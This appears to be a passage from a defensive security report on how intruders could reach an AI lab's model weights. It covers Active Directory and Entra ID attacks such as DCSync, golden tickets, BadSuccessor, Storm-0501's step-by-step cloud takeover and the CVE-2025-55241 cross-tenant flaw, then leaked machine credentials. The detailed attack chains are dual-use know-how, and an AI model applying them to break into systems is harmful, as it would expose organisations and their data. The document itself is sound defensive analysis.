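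An intruder with replication rights can copy every password hash in the domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and some older Windows protocols accept the hash itself as proof of identity. Domain controllers regularly send each other changes to the Active Directory database, and in a technique called DCSync, the intruder imitates a domain controller and requests the data. Domain administrators have replication rights by default. A company can't remove these rights entirely because Active Directory can't work without them, but it can limit them to very few accounts. It also has to protect backups, since an intruder who finds a copy of the database on a file share can get the same hashes.

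The copied data includes the krbtgt key, which lets the intruder forge a "golden ticket", a ticket-granting ticket that names any user and any groups. One popular attack tool makes these tickets valid for ten years by default.

| Attack | What the intruder gets | How long it lasts | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberoasting | The password of a service account | Until someone changes that password | One account requests tickets for many services in a short time |
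| Certificate in another person's name | Login as that person | Until the certificate expires or someone revokes it, even if the person changes their password | The requester and the name on the certificate differ, but the server does not log requests by default |
| DCSync | Password hashes for every account, including krbtgt | Until each password changes | A replication request from something other than a domain controller |
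| Golden ticket | Login as any user, with any group membership | Until administrators change the krbtgt password twice | A request for a service ticket with no earlier login to match it |

These traces can be hard to distinguish from normal activity. Kerberoasting produces the same log entries as normal work, and a patient intruder can avoid a noticeable burst of requests by asking for one ticket a day. A skilled intruder can also make a replication request appear to come from a real domain controller, or give a golden ticket the usual ten-hour lifetime. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests planting decoy accounts that nobody has a reason to use, so that any request involving them is suspicious.

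### BadSuccessor

In May 2025, the security company Akamai published *BadSuccessor* (Gordon, 2025), which describes a much shorter route using a new type of managed service account in Windows Server 2025. Microsoft designed these accounts to replace old service accounts and inherit their permissions. Gordon found that someone who controlled one could mark it as the replacement for any other account, including a domain administrator's, without any rights over that other account. The domain controller then gave the new account all of the other account's rights.

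An intruder with permission to create objects in any one part of the directory could create the new account themselves. In 91% of the environments that Akamai examined, some users outside the domain administrators group had the necessary permissions. A single Windows Server 2025 domain controller was enough to expose a domain, even if the company had never used the new account type.

Microsoft rated the problem as moderate and did not fix it immediately, reasoning that an attacker already needed specific permissions. Gordon disagreed, and the 91% figure supports that view, since companies often grant these permissions without thinking of them as powerful.

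Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about BadSuccessor* (2025) dates the patch to August 12. A domain controller now checks that the two accounts refer to each other, so an intruder needs control of the target account as well. Gordon (2025), in *BadSuccessor Is Dead, Long Live BadSuccessor(?)*, found that the technique was still useful to an intruder with that control. An intruder who has already taken over a domain can use it to collect account keys without imitating replication, and so avoid alarms set for DCSync.

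A related technique, Ouroboros, followed in May 2026. It lets someone with enough permissions over one of the new accounts gain and keep the rights of the account it replaced. *The New Ouroboros Technique and How It Fits in dMSA's Security Model* (Gordon, 2026) still recommends the account type because it makes service credentials harder to steal. A company that uses it should let only its most trusted administrators create or change these accounts.

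### How Active Directory connects to Entra ID

A program called Entra Connect runs on a company's own server and copies accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID. Companies can then handle cloud logins in several ways.

The default is password hash synchronization, in which the server also sends password hashes to the cloud. It reads them through an Active Directory account that has the replication rights DCSync requires. An intruder with administrator rights on this one server can steal that account's credentials and copy every password hash in the domain.

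With pass-through authentication, Entra ID sends each login to an agent on the company's server, and the agent checks the password against Active Directory. Password hashes stay on premises. But an intruder who controls the agent can make it approve any password, or record employees' passwords as they log in. One sign of this is a login that the agent approved but no domain controller recorded.

Other companies use a federation server, which signs tokens that Entra ID accepts. The SolarWinds attackers stole the signing keys from such servers.

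All three arrangements are more dangerous if the company also synchronizes its administrators' accounts. Someone who can reset an administrator's password in Active Directory can then log in to the cloud with the new password, unless a second factor or another login rule stops them.

An intruder could sometimes take over a cloud administrator's account even if it was not synchronized with Active Directory. When a new account is synchronized from Active Directory, Entra ID looks for an existing cloud account for the same person. If one has the same hidden identifier (a "hard match"), Active Directory takes control of that account and overwrites its details, including the password. Nahum, of the security company Semperis, described how an attacker could abuse this, and Microsoft classed it as an important vulnerability.

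Microsoft first planned to block these takeovers in March 2026, then gave the date as June 1 (Microsoft, 2026), and its documentation now lists July 1. The block covers cloud accounts that hold a privileged role, are eligible for one, or are already linked to another Active Directory account. It does not change matching by email address or username (Microsoft, 2026). That kind of matching already excludes administrators by default, but a researcher who can read model weights may have no administrator role. A lab that synchronizes accounts should turn off both kinds of matching once initial setup is complete.

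How far Entra ID should trust Active Directory is still changing. *Advanced Active Directory to Entra ID lateral movement techniques* (Mollema, 2025) covers attacks on the link that start from full control of Active Directory. According to the talk's DEF CON abstract, it is "still somewhat unclear" whether a security boundary exists between the two, even after several years of hardening.

### Storm-0501

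In August 2025, Microsoft described how a criminal group it calls Storm-0501 used this link to steal and destroy a large company's cloud data. The company had several subsidiaries, each with its own Active Directory domain and Entra ID tenant. Trust relationships connected the domains.

The group already had domain administrator rights in one subsidiary. It looked for computers without Microsoft's endpoint security software and found an unmonitored Entra Connect server, which it used as a base. It copied password hashes with DCSync, then used the synchronization account to map the subsidiary's cloud tenant. It tried to log in to the tenant as several privileged users, but multifactor authentication and other login rules blocked it.

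The group then moved through the connected domains to a second Entra Connect server, which served a different tenant. There it found a synchronized account, made for software, with the global administrator role, which can change almost anything in a tenant. Nobody had registered a second factor for the account.

1. The group reset the account's password in Active Directory, and Entra Connect copied the new password to the cloud.
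2. It logged in with that password. Entra ID asked it to register a second factor, so it registered its own.
3. The tenant accepted administrator logins to its Azure management site only from computers that belonged to both Active Directory and Entra ID. The group tried several machines until it found a server that qualified.
4. It connected a tenant of its own as a trusted federation partner, which let it log in as almost any user later.
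5. It used the global administrator role to give itself control of every Azure subscription, the units in which the company held its cloud resources.

The group stole the access keys to the company's storage, copied the data out and deleted much of the original along with the backups. It then used one of the hacked accounts to demand a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

Storm-0501 got from Active Directory to the cloud through synchronization that worked as Microsoft designed it, so the group did not need a software flaw. Requiring a second factor protected the first tenant, but in the second tenant one forgotten account let the group past the same kind of requirement.

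The fifth step matters most to a lab that stores weights in Azure. A global administrator can't automatically read stored files, but can get that right in a couple of operations. An approval rule like OpenAI's would not stop this if the lab enforced it only in its own request system. Network restrictions may not help either, since Storm-0501 changed the settings of storage accounts that were closed to the internet to open them. A lab would have to enforce its limits in a system that the tenant's administrators can't change.

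The group chooses its victims opportunistically and has attacked school districts and hospitals. A state agency that wanted a lab's weights could use the same attack path more patiently, and would have no reason to reveal itself by deleting anything.

### From the cloud back to the company's own servers

Account information mostly flows from Active Directory to Entra ID, so attacks from Entra ID on Active Directory are less common. One such attack uses Cloud Kerberos Trust, which lets employees who log in to Entra ID without a password also use on-premises systems. This requires Active Directory to trust Entra ID's information about the user. Mollema's *Obtaining Domain Admin from Azure AD by abusing Cloud Kerberos Trust* shows that an attacker who controls Entra ID can use this trust to become a domain administrator.

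Device management offers another route. Many companies use a cloud service such as Microsoft Intune to install software on their computers, and its administrators can run programs on every machine it manages. An intruder with that access can steal a domain administrator's credentials from any managed machine the administrator uses. Robbins (2020), in *Death from Above*, looked for ways to move from the cloud into on-premises domains because a single cloud tenant could connect domains that do not trust each other.

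If a lab trains models in its own data center but uses Microsoft's cloud for email and documents, an intruder who takes over the office tenant may be able to reach the data center through a feature that somebody turned on for convenience. The lab should therefore check the link between the tenant and the data center in both directions, and keep computers that administer the data center out of the office's device management service.

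### Protecting the link

Microsoft's rule is that privileged software on premises must not be able to affect privileged accounts in the cloud. The most important step is to give every cloud administrator a separate account that exists only in Entra ID. Storm-0501 could have reset any password in Active Directory without affecting such an account.

Microsoft advises companies to find and replace synchronized accounts that hold a powerful role or are eligible for one. The search should include accounts made for software, since Storm-0501 got in through one. Microsoft's *Use cloud-only privileged accounts* rates the change as medium effort for IT teams and says it has little effect on administrators' daily work.

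A cloud-only account is still exposed if an administrator uses it on a laptop that belongs to the domain, because an intruder with domain administrator rights can take over the laptop and copy the cloud session. Administrators should use a dedicated machine that Active Directory does not manage. They should also register a second factor when they create the account, so that nobody else can register one first.

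Companies should protect synchronization servers as strictly as domain controllers. The Australian Signals Directorate puts both in the highest tier, along with federation servers, certificate authorities and backup servers. This means that only a few top-tier administrators may log in, they must use secure workstations, and the server runs nothing else. Companies should also monitor these servers. The first synchronization server that Storm-0501 compromised had no endpoint security software.

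Microsoft has reduced what an intruder can do with the synchronization account. It removed unused permissions from the account's role in August 2024, but Tenable argued in *Despite recent security hardening, Entra ID synchronization feature remains open for abuse* that this was not enough. Microsoft has since restricted the role further. It also required customers to upgrade their synchronization software by September 30, 2026 to a version that synchronizes through a dedicated Microsoft application (Microsoft, 2026).

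Microsoft recommends that customers allow the synchronization account to connect only from known addresses and store its keys in the server's security chip. Like a hardware security module, the chip protects the keys from being copied, but an intruder on the server could still use them.

### Labs without Active Directory

Many AI labs are young companies that started with cloud services, and some may have no Active Directory. Those labs would avoid much of what this section describes, because they have no domain controllers for an intruder to imitate, no synchronization server, and no old Windows server in the office from which someone could change a cloud administrator's password.

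AI labs without Active Directory still have global administrators, or the equivalent at another identity provider. Everything Storm-0501 did after it logged in to the cloud would have worked at a company with no Active Directory. An intruder could get the same role by stealing an administrator's session, as happened at Okta customers in 2023.

Training clusters are another exception because they run Linux and their operators often manage accounts in a separate directory. The open-source directory FreeIPA uses Kerberos and has its own krbtgt key, so an intruder who takes over its main server can forge tickets much as in Active Directory. Other clusters use a simpler directory without Kerberos, but its administrator can still add an account to the group allowed to read the weights. A cluster directory can be easy to overlook because the team that runs the company's logins may not run it.

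A lab may also acquire Active Directory by buying a company that uses it. The quickest way to give the new employees access is to connect the two directories. Storm-0501's victim had roughly this setup, and the intruders crossed from one subsidiary to another. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that domains are not security boundaries, because an intruder who controls a domain controller can get around even a one-way trust. A lab would do better to give the employees new accounts and keep the old directory separate until the lab can shut it down.

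Growth can also leave a lab with an Active Directory. Microsoft notes that some customers start in the cloud and later build one to use on-premises systems. For older business applications, it suggests Entra Domain Services, a hosted version in which Microsoft runs the domain controllers. This saves the lab some work, but the lab must still protect the domain's accounts and passwords.

It is not known how many frontier labs run Active Directory. In 2024, OpenAI named Entra ID as the basis for identity in its research systems, but companies use Entra ID with or without Active Directory. A lab that belongs to a larger, older company may depend on directories that its own security team does not control.

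## Attacks that cross from one customer's tenant to another's

Anyone can open a tenant on a cloud identity service, and a flaw in the service can let an attacker enter a lab's tenant from their own without first stealing anything from the lab or its suppliers.

Customers of a cloud identity provider largely share the same software, which keeps their tenants separate by checking each request. The software compares the tenant that issued the caller's token with the tenant whose data the caller wants, and refuses the request if the caller has no right to cross between them. Every part of the service that accepts tokens has to make this check, including old parts that few people still use. If one part doesn't, all customers can be exposed, however carefully they have configured their own tenants.

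### The missing check in Entra ID

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found an omission of this kind that could have made him a global administrator in almost any Entra ID tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) traces the flaw to an undocumented type of token and an old programming interface.

Microsoft's services used these "actor tokens" to act for a user in the background. For example, when someone creates a group through Exchange Online, Exchange has to record the group in Entra ID on that person's behalf.

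1. Exchange requests an actor token from an old Microsoft login service. The token carries a signature, names the tenant it belongs to and states that Exchange may act for other people.
2. Exchange places the actor token inside a second token, which it writes itself. This outer token names a user and a tenant, and nobody signs it.
3. The receiving service checks the signature on the inner token, then handles the request as if it came from the user named in the outer one.

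An actor token let Exchange act as anyone in the tenant for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. Customers could get actor tokens too, because an administrator could add a credential to the Exchange application in their own tenant. Mollema did this in his test tenant.

Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing the directory, failed to check that the tenant in the outer token matched the tenant in the signed one. When Mollema changed the outer tenant, he expected a refusal but got an error message that the user did not exist in that tenant, which suggested that the interface had accepted the token. Once he supplied the identifier of a real user in another of his test tenants, the interface returned that tenant's data.

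An attacker needed only the victim tenant's identifier, which is public, and the netId of one of its users. Microsoft assigned these internal numbers roughly in sequence, so an attacker could guess a valid one in minutes to hours. Attackers could find netIds faster through guest accounts. When a company invites an outsider into its tenant, its directory stores the guest's netId, which an attacker could use to enter the guest's home tenant and look for more guests there. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have gathered within minutes the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants, although he tested the steps only in his own.

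The attacker could have posed as an ordinary user to list the global administrators, then posed as one of them. The attacker could then have created accounts, changed login rules and taken control of Azure subscriptions, as Storm-0501 did with a stolen administrator account. A lab that stored weights in Azure would have had no setting to prevent this. Conditional Access, Entra ID's system of login rules, can require a security key or a managed laptop, but it did not apply to actor tokens.

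The attack would also have left few records. Microsoft did not log the creation of actor tokens, and any such log would have been in the attacker's tenant. Azure AD Graph did not log reads either. Changes usually produced an audit entry that appeared to show a real administrator at work, except that it combined the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this mismatch, and a lab can still run it on any audit logs kept from before the fix.

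Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft released a worldwide fix on July 17. On August 6, Microsoft stopped customers from using credentials like Mollema's to get actor tokens for the old interface. Microsoft issued the identifier CVE-2025-55241 on September 4, and Mollema published his account on September 17. According to Practical 365, the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

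Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal records, which may well be better than its customers' logs. But customers could not confirm the finding themselves, because an attacker who only read a directory would have left no trace in it.

### Similar flaws in 2026

Attackers did exploit a less serious flaw the following year, in Entra Connect Health, a cloud service that monitors identity servers on customers' premises. *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata* (Reyes, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced the flaw on July 23, found it on November 9 and fixed it on November 19. Attackers read administrators' email addresses and details of how tenants were set up. Microsoft found no sign that they had changed anything, and said the flaw did not expose passwords, tokens or valid keys. Microsoft has not disclosed who the attackers were or how many tenants they reached.

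Those email addresses could help an attacker choose whom to phish, as could the list of support users stolen from Okta. Microsoft advised customers to warn their security teams about this risk and to use phishing-resistant logins for privileged accounts.

Another flaw let people who had not logged in obtain information about arbitrary Entra ID tenants from error messages. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure Entra ID OAuth Device Code Grant Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft received the report on March 31, more than five months before the public advisory on September 9.

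In April, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that helps run cloud systems. Network World (2026) reports that the flaw let outsiders watch the agent's activity, including its exchanges with users. Labs that give agents access to their infrastructure should treat the agents' conversations as sensitive, since they may contain details an intruder could use.

In August, Microsoft disclosed a maximum-severity flaw that could let an attacker with no account run code on Entra ID's own systems. Jones (2026), in *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID*, reports that Microsoft's staff found it and that customers did not need to act. Circuit Magazine reports that Microsoft initially marked the flaw as exploited, then said it had done so by mistake. Microsoft's description does not establish whether an attacker could have reached customers' tenants, but code running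 inside a shared identity service might bypass the checks that separate them.

### An identity provider added by an intruder

Some attacks cross between tenants because a customer's settings allow it. The intruders who took over Okta administrator accounts in summer 2023 connected their own identity provider to victims' tenants through a feature called inbound federation. Companies use this feature after mergers to give new colleagues quick access to shared applications.

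Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) explains how the intruders posed as employees. They changed a username in their own identity provider to match a real employee's. The victim's tenant then accepted the login and gave them access to the employee's applications. Matthews (2023), in *Okta cross-tenant impersonation*, links the technique to the ransomware attack on the casino company MGM.

A customer can do much more about this than about a missing check at the vendor. The intruder first needs an administrator account with the right to add an identity provider, and adding one leaves an entry in the customer's own log. Okta recommends alerts on such entries, repeated login checks for sensitive actions and temporary administrator rights, much as it did after its own breach. It also advises customers to have two people approve the most powerful rights and to prevent help desk staff from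 resetting senior administrators' login factors.

A lab that does not use inbound federation can also set an alert for any login through an outside provider, which is particularly useful because normal work should never trigger it. If a lab does use inbound federation, it should keep a short list of approved connections so that it can tell an intruder's provider from the legitimate ones.

### Applications that accept the wrong tenant's users

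An application can also let an outsider in by misreading a genuine token. Omer Cohen of the security company Descope disclosed one version of this mistake, called nOAuth, in June 2023.

Under the OpenID Connect standard, applications should identify a user by the issuer and subject fields together, because only that combination is certain to be unique and stable. Some developers use the email address instead. But Entra ID lets an administrator give a user any email address, even one at a domain the administrator's company does not own. An attacker can therefore create a user in their own tenant with a researcher's address and log in to the application, which opens the researcher's account.

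Microsoft responded by removing unverified email addresses from the tokens it issues to most applications (Microsoft, 2023). Applications registered since June 2023 do not receive these addresses by default. Some older applications still do, and developers can turn the addresses back on. SecurityWeek notes that some early reports wrongly described the problem as fixed, when the remedy depends on each application's developer.

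A developer can register an application with Entra ID to accept users from one tenant or from any tenant. If it accepts users from any tenant, the application's own code has to decide which users to admit, and developers often don't realize this. *BingBang* reports that Wiz researchers logged in to an internal Microsoft site with an account from their own tenant. The site controlled content on the Bing search engine, and they used it to replace *Dune* with *Hackers* in a list of film soundtracks. They also showed that an attacker could have stolen tokens for Bing users' Office 365 data.

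Microsoft corrected the fault and said that nobody had gained unintended access (Microsoft, 2023). However, according to Wiz, Microsoft also advised customers to check each application's logs for past misuse, because Azure Active Directory's logs were not enough to reveal it. A customer that had not kept those logs could not have confirmed that nobody had gained unintended access to its own applications.

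The same mistake was still common at Microsoft two years later. In *Consent & Compromise*, Bernard (2025) found 22 internal Microsoft applications that he could log in to with an outside account. One let him run code on Microsoft's build infrastructure. Many sent visitors to the login page for Microsoft's own tenant, but a visitor could change that address and log in through another tenant. Bernard blames a division of work in which one team registers an application, another writes it, and each assumes the other has restricted who can log in.

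Researchers have measured how often both mistakes occur:

| Study | Mistake | Applications tested | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz, 2023 | Accepts any tenant's users | Multi-tenant applications on two Azure services | About 1,300 | About 25% |
| Bernard, 2024–2025 | Accepts any tenant's users | 176 multi-tenant applications at Microsoft | 22 | 12.5% |
| Semperis, 2024 | Identifies users by email | 104 | 9 | 8.7% |
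| Semperis, 2025 | Identifies users by email | 38 | 2 | 5.3% |

TechTarget reports the figure of 1,300 and says the applications belonged to more than 500 organizations. These shares can't be compared directly or applied to all business software. For the 2024 tests, Woodruff of Semperis chose applications that let anyone sign up, which may be more or less secure than products sold through a sales team. Bernard also found that 2% of his own firm's clients were affected, but this is a share of companies rather than applications.

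A lab can fix its own applications fairly easily. It should list those registered to accept any tenant, restrict the ones that don't need outside users, and make the rest check the issuer or tenant field. An employee can then test each one by trying to log in from a separate tenant. Lab staff build many internal tools, and a misconfigured dashboard for training runs could expose research to anyone with a free Microsoft account.

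A lab has fewer options when the nOAuth flaw is in a supplier's product. The lab's multifactor and Conditional Access rules don't apply, because the attacker logs in through another tenant. Woodruff suggests comparing the application's login records with those of Entra ID, but the two often lack a common identifier. The lab can also test the product with its own accounts, press the supplier for a fix, or stop using the product. A supplier's assurance is weak evidence without a test, because Woodruff found vulnerable products from companies that held security certifications and from some that believed they had already fixed the problem.

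The damage can extend beyond the application. One product that Woodruff tested in late 2025 had permission to read and send users' Microsoft 365 email, so an attacker who took over a user's account there could send email as that user. Microsoft rated the report moderate and closed the case. Semperis rates the problem severe, which seems closer to the risk for a lab if the affected product can read a researcher's email.

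### What a second tenant can and cannot protect

Suppose a lab uses one Entra ID tenant for office work and another for the environment that holds its model weights. The second tenant has its own administrators, who use separate accounts and computers, and the lab has not connected the two tenants.

1. An intruder steals a global administrator's session in the office tenant. They can reset passwords, add an identity provider and create accounts there.
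2. Those rights end at the edge of the office tenant. The weights tenant does not accept its tokens, so the intruder has to steal a second administrator account from a smaller and better protected group.
3. But Microsoft's software enforces that boundary for both tenants. An attacker who finds a missing tenant check does not need an administrator account in either of them.
4. With CVE-2025-55241, the attacker could have gone straight to the weights tenant from a tenant of their own. They would have needed its public identifier and one user's netId. Having fewer users would have made the guessing slower, but no setting in the tenant would have stopped it.

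A calculation illustrates the benefit of the separate tenant. Let *a* be the yearly chance that an intruder takes over the tenant by stealing an account, and *v* the yearly chance that someone exploits a flaw across the vendor's service. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*). With invented values of 5% for *a* in the office tenant and 0.2% for *v*, the total is about 5.2%. If the separate tenant cuts *a* to 0.5%, the total falls to about 0.7%. Further work on administrator accounts cannot bring the total below 0.2%, because it does not reduce *v*.

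The second tenant is therefore well worth having, since stolen accounts cause many more known breaches than vendor-wide flaws do. It also limits the damage from some flaws in the vendor's software. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone with a limited role for managing AI agents take over other applications in the same tenant, and potentially become the tenant's global administrator. An intruder who used that flaw in the office tenant would still have been outside the weights tenant.

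| Problem | What the lab can do | Does a second tenant at the same vendor help? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's service omits a tenant check | Keep audit logs and search them after a disclosure | No |
| An intruder adds an identity provider | Protect administrator accounts and monitor new connections | Yes, if it has separate administrators |
| A supplier's application identifies users by email | Test the application, or stop using it | No, because the attacker never logs in to the lab's tenant |
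| The lab's application accepts any tenant | Restrict the application or check the issuer | No, because the application accepts outside users wherever the lab registers it |

A tenant in one of the vendor's national clouds, which serve governments and similar customers, might offer more separation, though many labs may not qualify for one. Mollema thinks his attack would probably not have crossed from the public cloud into a national cloud, because national clouds use their own signing keys, but he could not test this. He also thinks the attack would likely have worked between two tenants in the same national cloud.

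### How quickly vendors find and fix flaws

One argument for large vendors is that Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-55241 in three days, for every customer at once. Few labs could repair their own identity software that fast. Microsoft also has specialists who look for such flaws, and one of them found the August 2026 flaw in Entra ID.

Self-run systems have serious flaws too. Mollema's *I'm in your cloud* shows that when a company ran Exchange partly on its own servers, those servers held a credential that an intruder could use to impersonate any of the company's users in Exchange Online and SharePoint. Microsoft's design was partly at fault, but the intruder would have got in through a server that the customer had to protect.

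These are good reasons for most companies to stay with a large vendor, but a fast repair helps only after somebody reports the flaw. Practical 365 points out that CVE-2025-55241 went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft started after the Storm-0558 attack. An outside researcher later found it by chance while testing variations for a talk. The Entra Connect Health flaw existed for 109 days before Microsoft found it, and the repair took another ten days.

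A flaw in a shared service is also more useful to an attacker than a flaw in one lab's configuration, because the attacker can use it against every lab that depends on the service. This gives an intelligence agency a reason to search harder for such flaws and to use them sparingly to avoid detection. A lab that expects such an attacker has to consider whether its weights should depend on the same vendor as its email, even if that vendor repairs flaws faster than the lab could.

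A lab can also look for these flaws itself. Mollema found the missing check using only his own test tenants, so a lab's security team could do similar work within the vendor's testing rules. The team would not find every missing check, but it could focus on the interfaces that the lab's weights environment uses.

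## Service accounts, API keys and other machine credentials

A training job that restarts overnight can't type a password or touch a security key, so its developer gives it a machine credential in advance. This could be, for example, the password of a service account, or an API key, which is a long random string that a service accepts in place of a login.

Many of these credentials never expire, because replacing one can break every program that uses it. They can also keep working after the person who created them leaves. Closing a departing engineer's account at the identity provider may not disable a storage key the engineer created, because the storage service accepts the key without checking with the identity provider.

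### Where a lab keeps machine credentials

| Where the credential sits | What it is for | Could it read weights directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and inference jobs | Loading and saving model files | Yes |
| Settings and scripts for storage buckets (file stores in a cloud service) | Opening the files in a bucket | Yes, if the bucket holds weights |
| Research notebooks | Running experiments, often with a key that a researcher pasted in | Yes, if the experiments load a model |
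| Build pipelines, which test and package code | Fetching code and publishing finished software | Usually not, but an intruder could change software that later runs with access to weights |
| Vendors | Exchanging data with the lab or running its models | Only if the lab shares its models with the vendor |
| AI agents | Reading code, starting jobs and using internal tools | Yes, if the agent can start a job that loads a model |

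A lab can check these answers by listing every identity that has permission to read the stored weights, then finding every place that holds a credential for any of those identities.

The API keys that a lab issues to its customers are less dangerous, since they let a customer send prompts to a model but not open its files. Stolen customer keys can still help a rival imitate the model through distillation, which means collecting its answers in huge numbers to train another model. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) describes an October intrusion at OpenCode, a coding tool whose hosted service stored customers' keys. OpenCode linked the intrusion to distillation. Deleting a key from the service did not disable it, because only the AI company that issued the key could revoke it.

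### How often these credentials leak

Developers often write credentials ("secrets") into their code and then publish the code by mistake. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, up 34% in a year. Public commits grew faster, by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. However, SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that commits written with an AI assistant were twice as likely to contain a secret, and that leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%.

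Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search for leaked secrets in 224 million public repositories, which had been collected in August 2025 to train AI models. A leaked secret does little harm if its owner has already revoked it, so in July 2026 the researchers tried each candidate at the service that had issued it, and 543,699 worked. The median working credential had been public for 784 days. The sample leaves out any credential that was revoked or leaked during the eleven months between collection and testing.

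GitHub now blocks many secrets as developers try to publish them. Truffle Security found that this roughly halves the leak rate for the types GitHub recognizes, but 51.8% of the working credentials were of other types. Some leaked keys can also produce new credentials. A GitHub app, for example, uses its private key to request tokens for the organizations that installed it. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 working private keys for GitHub apps, some with administrator access.

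In November 2025, Wiz examined companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, and found verified leaks at 65% of those it examined. Its researchers searched places that ordinary scans often miss, including old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts. One token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Wiz did not name the company, and the models may not have been valuable, but anyone with the token could have downloaded them without a further break-in. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies either failed to reach them or got no reply.

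GitGuardian, Truffle Security and Wiz all sell products that find leaked secrets, so they benefit from alarming results. Truffle Security and Wiz tested whether the credentials worked, which makes their findings harder to dismiss than a raw count. All three searches covered public code, but credentials also collect in private logs and support messages, as Cursor discovered in autumn 2026.

### From one access key to a malicious extension

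Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, one of which was Cursor, an AI coding tool owned by SpaceX. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on October 24 an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them. Cursor has not said which intrusion exposed its key, but its *An update on our recent security incident* explains what the attacker did with the key.

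1. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket that the companies used to share data. The attacker obtained this key and copied data from the bucket. The key allowed reading only.
2. The bucket held records of coding agent sessions, which Cursor had permission to use for training. A small number of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. The attacker used those credentials to enter several outside services that Cursor's staff relied on. There the attacker found archived source code, support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
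4. On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to write to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons. The attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there.
5. Users who requested the affected versions could receive the altered copies for about 11 hours, until Cursor removed them. At most 5,000 people did.

The extension tried to set up a permanent remote connection to each developer's computer. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that the attempt failed on most machines because the attacker's code had errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension still installed the attacker's login key and sent back details of the computer. Anthropic's own systems and official extension were unaffected.

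Read-only access to this bucket was dangerous because its files contained credentials with wider permissions, much like the support cases in the Drift thefts. An administrator thinking about what a vendor might damage can overlook this risk. Cursor could have stopped the attack by restricting the key to Fireworks' network addresses or by scanning the bucket for secrets before sharing it. It has since expanded both protections. A signature made by Anthropic and checked on the user's computer could also have exposed the altered extension, because the attacker had bypassed the marketplace's normal source and written directly to the cache.

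Cursor releases its own application from a separate code hosting system. The attacker never entered that system, and the keys that sign the releases stayed safe, so the attacker could reach at most 5,000 people through one extension instead of everyone who installed a Cursor update.

Other Fireworks customers had little warning. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that someone used working Fireworks credentials to enter a cloud environment that Uber had set up for Fireworks, and read driver's license data there without triggering Uber's alerts. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks said on November 6, almost two weeks after the second intrusion, that customer data might be involved. The data turned out to include chat transcripts.

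The breach also exposed model weights. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Fireworks found it had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. They were probably worth much less than a frontier model. Fireworks blamed a criminal group and connected the breach to a wave of attacks by thieves who resell access to AI models. Greig cites fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some victims of such attacks. If the group that breached Fireworks had the same motive, it reached model weights even though it mainly wanted computing time.

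### Replacing stored secrets with short-lived credentials

A lab can check each program's identity when the program requests access, instead of giving it a permanent secret. The platform running the program supplies evidence, called an attestation, of which program is running and where. An issuer then gives the program a credential that lasts for minutes, and the storage system checks that credential before returning a file.

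SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs and giving them credentials. Each program gets an identifier that resembles a web address, such as `spiffe://lab.example/training/run-7`, inside a signed certificate or token. SPIRE, an open-source implementation, issues tokens and certificates that by default last five minutes and one hour, respectively.

Large cloud providers accept such tokens through workload identity federation. An administrator configures which issuer the cloud service trusts and which permissions each identifier gets. The cloud service then issues its own temporary credential in exchange for a valid token. This resembles employee federation, except that a program logs in instead of a person.

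Suppose a training job called run-7 crashes, and a new copy has to load the latest checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.

1. Before the run, two engineers register a rule. It gives the run-7 identifier only to a job that uses a particular service account and an approved software image, on a machine in the training cluster.
2. When a machine in the cluster starts, its security chip proves to the issuer which machine it is. The issuer gives a credential to a small helper program on that machine.
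3. The job starts and asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't send a password. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request, and asks the cluster software which service account and image the process is using.
4. The details match the rule, so the issuer signs a token for run-7. The token names the cloud's credential service as its audience and expires in five minutes.
5. The cloud service checks the signature, issuer, audience, identifier and expiry. It returns a credential that can read run-7's checkpoint folder for 15 minutes, the shortest period that Amazon's cloud allows.
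6. The storage system checks this credential on each request and sends the files. If the job needs more time, it repeats the last three steps.

If a researcher copied a credential that expires after 15 minutes into a notebook and published the notebook the next day, the credential would no longer work. The median working credential that Truffle Security found had been public for a little over two years.

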